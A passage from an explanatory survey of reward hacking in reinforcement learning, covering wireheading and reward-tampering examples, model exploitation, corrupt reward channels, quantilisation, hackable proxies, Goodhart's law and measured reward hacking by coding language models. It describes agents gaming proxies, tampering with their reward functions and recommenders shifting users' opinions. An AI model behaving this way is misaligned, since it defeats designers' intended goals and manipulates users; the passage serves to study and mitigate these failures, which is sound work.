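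The result is different if the switch instead feeds the camera a picture of a spotless floor. If the reward function takes that picture as its input, the present function will also return 3, and pressing is again worth 27. The same is true if the present function already contains a bug that gives 3 points for idling. Scoring by the present function removes the robot's reason to change the function, but it doesn't correct flaws in the function or its inputs.

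To score futures this way, the robot must also be able to run its reward function on states that have not happened, which many agents cannot do. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* discusses agents that can only learn about the reward function from its outputs, and cites MuZero as an example of a system with learned reward and value models. Such a reward model could generalise in either of the first two ways. Before any tampering, "reward is the number that arrives" and "reward is the amount of dirt removed" fit the records equally well. After one recorded case of tampering, only the first still fits, so further training will push the model towards predicting the signal.

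The remaining option is to stop the simulation early and use a learned value estimate for the rest. Suppose the robot simulates one step. It has cleaned for a long time, so it correctly values staying in the workroom at 10. Cleaning is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Pressing is worth 0 + 0.9 × V, where V is the robot's estimate for the second state. The robot has never been there, so V depends entirely on how the value function generalises.

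| Estimated value of the second state | Value of pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the starting value in a table) | 0 | Clean |
| 10 (the network treats it like the workroom) | 9 | Clean |
| 15 (an overestimate of its intended value, but still below its observed value) | 13.5 | Press |
| 30 (its true value in observed reward) | 27 | Press |

The robot presses if V is above about 11.1, so a guess of 15 leads it to press. The 3 points it then receives per step will seem to confirm the guess, and training will raise the estimate to 30.

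Real systems combine predicted rewards with value estimates, and the value estimate can matter far more. DreamerV3 simulates 16 steps with γ = 0.997. If the reward stays constant forever, about 95% of the discounted total comes after those steps and has to be estimated by the critic. How such an agent responds to a possible exploit therefore depends heavily on what its critic has learned.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives some reasons why a value function might not attach value to the reward signal itself. Learning assigns credit when a reward is unexpected. If an agent already predicts its rewards from ordinary events, such as eating sweets, those rewards are not unexpected when it later discovers the signal inside its own machinery, so the signal gains no extra value. Credit may also go mainly to events that come slightly before the reward. The post predicts that any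 drive to wirehead that does form will usually be one desire among several. These arguments rest on plausible learning rules, and a different rule could lead to a different result.

### Model exploitation

So far the robot's model has been accurate. When a model has errors, planning tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each truly worth 10, using a model whose errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan is the one with the largest error in its favour, so it will have a predicted value of about 12.5 but deliver 10. This problem is called *model exploitation*, where a policy does well in the model because of the model's errors and then does badly in reality.

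Exploiting a model error differs from exploiting a flawed reward. A robot that presses the switch receives 3 points per step, whereas a robot that exploits an error in its model receives neither the observed nor the intended reward it predicted. If it keeps learning, the result becomes new data that can correct the model. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings (*offline* learning) gets no such correction.

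Random noise in the rewards does less harm than a consistent error. Timor and colleagues show that if the noise averages zero, REINFORCE's updates stay correct on average, and extra rollouts reduce the added variance. But a learned reward model makes the same error every time a rollout reaches a particular state, so extra rollouts do not average it away.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that, on the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, every model that does not order the policies exactly as the real environment does is exploitable, apart from trivial cases where every policy has the same value. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this. The theorem covers finite state and action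 spaces, and guarantees only that a misranked pair exists. The difference in value between the two policies may be tiny, and a learning algorithm may never encounter the pair.

The paper also connects model exploitation with reward hacking. Whenever a wrong transition model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses them in the correct model. The converse does not hold, because if rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, only a wrong reward function can misrank the policies.

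To measure how serious the errors can be, the paper allows misrankings up to a tolerance ε, measured in units of return, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action. No misranking exceeds ε in both the model and reality as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

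With γ = 0.9, the horizon and the largest possible return are both 10. To keep misrankings within a tenth of that return (ε = 1), the model may misplace at most about 1.2% of the probability. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative tolerance, the limit falls to about 0.11%, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate model.

Short simulations are therefore one remedy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes MBPO, a method that starts short rollouts from real states so that the policy rarely depends on distant predictions. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent that planned a short way ahead and replanned at every step received returns close to its predictions, though the test covered only one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. *WoVR* (2026) starts a robot's rollouts near the moments that decide success, such as a contact, so errors have less time to build up beforehand.

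In recent video models for robots, these errors often turn a failed attempt into a success, for example by making an object rise with a gripper that missed it. *DreamTrue* (2026) replayed 240 sequences of robot actions in several world models and compared the outcomes with a simulator. The baseline models showed completed tasks after failed grasps, mostly for policies that rarely succeeded. *DreamTrue*'s training method reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. Because the action sequences were fixed, these errors were present before any policy could exploit them.

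Liu and colleagues found the same optimism and traced it partly to training data that consisted mostly of successful demonstrations. They added recordings of failures and trained their world model to match what actually followed each sequence of actions. They compared policies on a real two-armed robot, with 50 trials on each of four tasks. Reinforcement learning in the uncorrected world model raised average success by 8 points over the starting policy, while learning in the corrected one raised it by 20. Some of that gap may come from exploitation, but a less accurate model would give a weaker training signal even if no policy exploited it.

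### Pessimism and its limits

Another remedy is to make the agent avoid futures that its model cannot predict reliably. A common way to estimate reliability is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The agent then optimises

adjusted reward = predicted reward − κ × disagreement

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulation in a bad state whenever it reaches a transition the model is too uncertain about.

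Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested how κ affected a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. They trained five prediction networks on recordings of an expert policy and measured disagreement as the variance between their predictions. With κ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or could not walk. With κ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With κ at 1, it learned to walk, and its reward in the model matched its performance outside. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced part of this pattern. Without a penalty, the policy earned more simulated reward but visited states where the model was less certain.

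*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that different datasets needed different penalty strengths. A penalty raised the score on one robotic-hand dataset from 20.8 to 35.9, but penalties consistently made the results worse on a set of maze tasks. An agent working from limited data may need to try something uncertain to reach its goal, and a penalty discourages this.

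Pessimism can also stop the workroom robot from pressing the switch, but only while the switch is unfamiliar. If the models disagree enough about the second state to produce a penalty of 2 points per step, the value of pressing falls from 27 to 0.9 × (3 − 2)/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the robot cleans. If the data include enough visits to the second state, all the models will correctly predict 3 points per step. The penalty then disappears and the robot presses the switch, because pessimism protects against errors in the agent's predictions and the error here is in the reward.

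### Revaluation

Suppose the designer notices the problem and corrects the second state's reward to 0. A robot that plans with the corrected reward function recalculates the value of pressing as 0 and cleans from the next step on. Changing behaviour by combining a new reward with existing knowledge of what leads to what is called *revaluation*.

After the repair, a Q-learning robot still has values of 27 stored for pressing and 30 for the second state. Its first press leads to a state it still values at 30, so the 27 does not change. While the robot idles there, each step lowers that state's value by 5%. If each stay lasts a hundred steps, the value of pressing falls to about 13.6 on the second press and about 6.8 on the third, and only then does the robot prefer to clean.

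Revaluation can also lead a planner to adopt an exploit sooner. If the planner learns from a single record that the second state gives 3 points per step, it can start pressing the switch immediately, while a model-free learner would need more experience of pressing it.

The distinction between model-based and model-free learning comes from psychology. Krueger and Griffiths recount how behaviourists such as Edward Thorndike explained behaviour by learned links between stimuli and responses, while Edward Tolman argued that animals also learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. Psychologists now distinguish *habitual* action, which repeats what has worked before, from *goal-directed* action, which depends on the expected outcome and its current value.

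*Outcome devaluation* is a standard test of whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. They tested the rats with the lever but no pellets, so the rats could not learn from new outcomes. After moderate training, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less, as expected if their pressing was goal-directed. Adams found that after much longer training, rats that disliked the pellets pressed about as often as rats that still liked them.

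In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a two-step task to separate model-based and model-free learning in people. Participants first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time. Option B had the opposite probabilities. On the second screen, participants chose between two more options, each of which might pay money. The chances of payment changed slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

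Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly on Y and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A led to a win, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B because B is more likely to lead to Y.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
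|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely A | More likely A |
| Rare screen, win | More likely A | More likely B |
| Usual screen, no win | Less likely A | Less likely A |
| Rare screen, no win | Less likely A | More likely A |

The participants used both model-free and model-based learning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the size of the effect depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare. Brain scans showed a similar mixture, with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward learning, reflecting both model-free and model-based prediction errors. The mixture could come from a Dyna-like arrangement, in which a model trains the habits by replaying experience, rather than from two systems competing for control. Krueger and Griffiths point to a later revaluation experiment whose results fit this arrangement.

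An agent with a model can still fail a revaluation test. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) gave agents a choice of two destinations, worth 4 and 2 points. After the agents had learned to go to the first, the researchers cut its reward to 1. They then let the agents practise only in a small area around the first destination, with no way to reach the second. An agent that revalues should now head for the second destination from nearly everywhere outside that area.

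Wan and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with three model-based methods that had learned the original task equally well. The only one that adapted used a one-step model and updated the values of states chosen at random across the grid. A second method updated only the state the agent was in, so the new reward never affected the values of distant states. A third used a model that predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions were still based on the agent's old policy. These two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while a model-free SARSA agent kept going to the first destination and collected 1 point.

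Two larger systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2 (DreamerV3's predecessor), also failed when tested on a simulated two-jointed arm. An earlier study had found the same for MuZero. DreamerV2's replay buffer still contained the old rewards, so its reward model kept overestimating the reward at the first destination. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A modified Dyna with a simpler, linear model avoided both problems and came close to the best possible score.

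Repairing the reward function may therefore not be enough to change such an agent's behaviour, because its records still contain rewards from before the repair. DreamerV3 also learns from replayed experience, so it could have the same problem. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a compromise between keeping all old experience and starting again, in which old experience is removed from the buffer locally.

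## Learning when the observed reward differs from the intended one

People can repair a flawed reward only after they notice the flaw. Until then, the agent has only the observed reward to learn from. An agent that knew its reward might be wrong could treat it as evidence about the task instead of as a definition of it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out when this helps.

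### Corrupt reward MDPs

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, adds one element to an ordinary MDP. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which plays the part of the intended reward. A corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R_observed(s) = C_s( R_true(s) )

The subscript means that C can change the reward differently in each state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, while in the rest of the house it may leave the reward unchanged. For the workroom robot, C would leave the reward for cleaning at 1 and turn the second state's 0 into 3 (dividing all the rewards by 3 would make them fit the scale).

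The model does not specify why a reward is wrong, so its results cover both gaming and tampering. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds side effects and avoiding supervision to the problems the model can describe. Unlike random noise, corruption does not average out, because the shower gives a reward of 1 every time.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the environment from the start. Because the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, the measure is the agent's regret in the worst environment of a whole class.

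### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class of possible environments contains every true reward function and every corruption function, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function is adjusted to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it cannot do well in both.

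For example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These rewards are correct in one possible world and swapped in the other. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower has a regret per step of 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. The larger of these is always at least one half, and the worst possible robot has a regret of 1.

If any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one, so a designer has to assume something about the corruption. None of the paper's examples satisfy the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true reward. For example, the observed reward in the shower is 1, but the true reward may be 0.

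### Why knowing about the corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of corrupt states to q. The designer may also know that certain states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory. To make the task easier, they also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. At least half of the states not known to be safe have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

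Two idealised Bayesian agents start with a probability for each possible world and update these probabilities as they observe rewards. One maximises its expected observed reward, while the other maximises its expected *true* reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Both can have nearly the worst possible regret, even in these easy environments.

Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two are corrupt. Once the second agent has visited them all, it learns nothing new from further visits. It settles on the state that seems best given its prior beliefs, say the one showing 1.0. But it would have seen the same rewards if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 had a true reward of 1.0. Only two states would then be corrupt, and the agent would get 0.9 less than the best state offers on every step from then on. With n states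 showing 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

This is a worst-case result. The second agent does as well as possible on average over its prior, so it may do well if that prior is realistic, but its observations cannot correct the prior if it is wrong.

### Judging a state from elsewhere

An ordinary reinforcement learner only learns a state's reward by being in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every observation of the shower's reward comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. (Decoupled approval, a later training algorithm, uses the same idea.)

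Suppose an environment has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the rewards the agent observes there. With decoupled feedback, the agent might be told in both states that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. If either value were wrong, both states would be corrupt, which is ruled out, so the agent can trust the report. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, so it sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either observation could be wrong, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

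If the reports disagree, the agent needs more of them. The general theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of the reports can be wrong. With two corrupt states, reports from five states are enough. Under either condition, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward falls to zero.

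Careful human evaluations in the laboratory and stories that describe many situations could both meet this condition. Demonstrations are less reliable because they mostly give information about states near the current one. The vote also assumes that the errors depend on where the agent is. If the supervisor is wrong about showers wherever the robot asks, every report will contain the same error.

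### Quantilisation

An agent that has only the ordinary reward can still reduce its worst-case regret by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this, called *quantilisation*, in 2016. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 100 states, one of them corrupt, and the threshold is 0.9. Since high rewards are common by assumption, at least ten states qualify. In the worst case exactly ten do, and one is the corrupt state with a true reward of 0. The agent has a 9 in 10 chance of picking a sound state, so it expects at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per step. Its regret is at most 0.19, whereas an agent that always picks the highest observed reward could earn nothing. With N states and the best choice of threshold, δ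 = 1 − √(q/N), the bound is

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The agent has to randomise over outcomes, because randomising over actions may not help. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred others lead to a corrupt state that has a slightly higher observed reward. An ε-greedy agent will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser will pick each state half the time.

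Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 states. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The average true rewards were:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning (softmax) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
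| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

ε-greedy Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilisers had about the same observed reward as this agent, roughly 0.92, but far more true reward. Their results varied a great deal between runs, as one would expect from an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

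The results with one goal tile fit the theory less well. At all three thresholds, the quantiliser chooses between the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so choosing each equally often would earn about 0.45. At δ = 0.8 it earned 0.049, so it must have ended up on the corrupt tile far more than half the time.

In most tasks, an agent also cannot earn high reward by staying in one place. For such tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser that chooses among policies that collect their rewards from different states. The quantiliser must first estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state, which they consider impractical.

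A similar idea is easier to apply in *best-of-n* selection, where a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best. This method favours answers that the reward model overrates. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the average error in the chosen answer grows without limit as n increases. The average error levels off if the choice is partly random, a technique originally meant to protect the privacy of the training data.

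### Hackable proxies

Counting corrupt states suits a broken sensor better than a badly chosen reward function, which may be slightly wrong almost everywhere. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) instead compare whole reward functions. They call the reward that the agent optimises the *proxy*. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy A scores higher than some policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

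In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and receives a fixed reward for each room it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy |

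A designer can therefore leave out some details safely, but the table gives no simple rule for which ones.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. In the first row, the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and so averages 0.5 on both rewards. Policy B cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days, averaging 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy ranks A above B, even though B has the higher true reward.

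Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any randomised policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not change the result. The result holds because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

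They prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later found that the proof works only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable if some policy could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, even though training would never find that policy. Hackability also doesn't indicate how bad the result will be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a policy trained on a hackable proxy could turn out beneficial or harmful. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every pair of policies, but some proxies may still work well in practice.

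### Goodhart's law as geometry

Whether training reaches a bad policy depends partly on the path it takes. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In reinforcement learning, this would mean that training on a proxy reward first raises the true reward and later lowers it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens.

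A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Because expected reward is linear in these frequencies, each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the optimal policy is the one whose occupancy measure lies furthest in that direction. The angle between two reward functions measures how much they differ, and at an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

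A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. A robot has an hour in which to deal with patches of dirt. Cleaning a patch takes 20 minutes, hiding one takes 10, and there are four hiding places. The proxy counts every patch that is no longer visible, while the true reward counts only those that are clean. (Fractions of a patch count too.)

| Stage of training | Cleaned | Hidden | Proxy | True reward |
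|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Best possible proxy score | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Training that follows the steepest rise in the proxy increases cleaning and hiding equally, since each patch cleaned or hidden adds 1 to the proxy. The proxy and the true reward both rise until the robot's hour is full, when training reaches a face of the solid. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot shifts time from cleaning to hiding, which lowers the true reward.

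Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, the angle is 45° and the steepest gain is 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The gain drops from 1.41 to 0.45 when the hour is full, so training stops as the true reward peaks at 2, short of the 3 the robot could earn by only cleaning.

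The experiments used small grids, trees and random MDPs, with randomly generated rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. This shows that the effect needs no unusual setup, though it doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs with rewards that people design. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall for every true reward within the angle. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

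### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers rarely know such an angle. They usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this in *Correlated Proxies*. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

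In one traffic simulation, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained on the proxy makes its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars queued on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal driving gave no information about how blocking the ramps would affect journey times.

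Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under it. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If χ² = 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound does not cover policies that do things the base policy never does, such as pressing a particular switch.

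The bound suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward during training. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions, not the states they lead to. This difference matters in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

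The table gives the true reward in four environments, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
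| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone, but only the occupancy penalty improved on the base policy everywhere. In the pandemic simulation, it still fell far short of training on the true reward, which is a risk of staying close to a mediocre policy. The table shows results at the best penalty strength for each method. A designer who could not measure the true reward would have to guess that strength or estimate r.

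Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to maximise its return under the worst of all reward functions with the assumed correlation, rather than under a single proxy. Their agent had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all the environments they tested. But the worst case is arbitrarily bad in states the base policy never visits, which strongly discourages the agent from entering them.

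Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy than Skalse and colleagues'. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected proxy is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments (traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on each. With five of the proxies, larger agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these cases, the change was sudden as agent size increased. In the traffic simulation, for example, small networks learned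 to merge smoothly, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the merging car.

Most of the proxies that failed were still positively correlated with the true reward, so a designer could not have ruled out failure by checking the correlation alone. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

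Pan and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models grew. Later results for language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in one environment, where hacking appeared only above a certain model size. In *SpecBench* (2026), however, stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though every model had some gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time across all the models it tested, but a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models.

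Pan and colleagues trained every agent on the same flawed proxy and varied only the agents' capability, whereas the coding benchmarks test finished models whose developers trained them in different ways, possibly including training against cheating. How a developer trains a model may affect its exploit rate more than its size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive and draws no general conclusion about scale.

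### What a model of the world changes

The theorems about flawed rewards apply to both model-free and model-based agents. The no-free-lunch theorem covers any rule for choosing actions from past observations, including planning. Skalse and colleagues' result is about policies, regardless of how the agent found them. Tabular Q-learning with enough exploration arrives at the policy that maximizes observed reward, and so does a planner that adds up accurately predicted rewards. If standing in the shower gives the most observed reward, both agents will stand there.

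They get there at different speeds and by different routes. If the robot that hides dirt learns gradually, it passes through a stage where it cleans two patches. Someone who inspects the floor could notice when the true reward starts to fall and stop the training. A planner that already has a good model and enough computing time can go straight to cleaning one patch and hiding four, so its owner would see no decline. A stopping rule that relies on watching real behaviour is therefore less useful for planners.

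A model can also make some of the remedies easier to apply. The simple quantiliser has to visit every state before it chooses, including any dangerous ones. A planner could instead use the model's predictions to list the good options and check how far each departs from a reference policy before it acts.

The model's predictions may also be wrong, and the theoretical guarantees are weaker for wrong models than for wrong rewards. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy reward exists under mild conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same conditions do not guarantee that a wrong but safe transition model exists. The argument for rewards does not carry over because value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

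The two kinds of agent may no longer share an optimum if the planner uses current-reward-function optimisation and its actions could change the reward function.

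## Tampering with the reward function

An agent whose actions can change its reward function can earn reward by changing that function as well as by doing the task. Whether a planner has a reason to change it depends on which reward function it plans with and what it expects to do after the change. Everitt and colleagues analyze several designs by drawing the causal structure of each agent's problem and checking which variables the agent could gain by influencing.

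### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for other relevant variables, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

An agent can gain by influencing a variable X only if the diagram has a path along the arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through X, to one of the agent's rewards. Otherwise, either the agent cannot change X or changing X does not affect its rewards.

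*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. Opinions therefore lie on a path from decision to reward, and the system may gain by changing them, for instance by stirring up emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, but the system would still have a reason to pick posts the user would like. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. If its training data include the effects of earlier posts on those opinions, the incentive to change them can return.

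Formally, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, changing X alone to the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected reward.

*Agent Incentives* proves that no test based on the graph alone could do better for problems with a single decision (choosing a whole policy for an MDP in advance counts as one). There is never an incentive without a path. When there is a path, some probabilities and rewards that fit the graph produce an incentive, but the actual ones may not. If a particular user's clicks happen not to depend on opinions, for example, there is no incentive despite the path. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists or how strong it is. The definition also excludes side effects, so an agent may change X a great deal while pursuing something else.

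Sometimes a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. Changing that variable can then increase the reward only by giving the agent better information for those decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) distinguishes this incentive for information from the incentive for direct control. In its fitness-tracker example, the agent has an incentive to control physical activity directly, but it has an incentive to influence the step count and the tracker's firmware only for the information they provide.

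### Rocks and diamonds

To represent tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a variable Θₜ to the ordinary MDP. It holds the parameters of the reward function in force at step t, so the observed reward is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The intended reward uses fixed parameters Θ∗ instead. The diagram contains the path that designers want, from action to state to reward. But it also contains a path from action to Θ to reward, so a standard agent may gain by changing its reward function. (It has no reason to do so if the function already gives every state the maximum reward.)

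Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are Θ_diamond = 1 and Θ_rock = −1. But the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. Two other tiles represent the stored parameters, and stepping on either tile flips its parameter between −1 and 1. The user stands directly below the agent's starting point, so avoiding the user takes a small detour.

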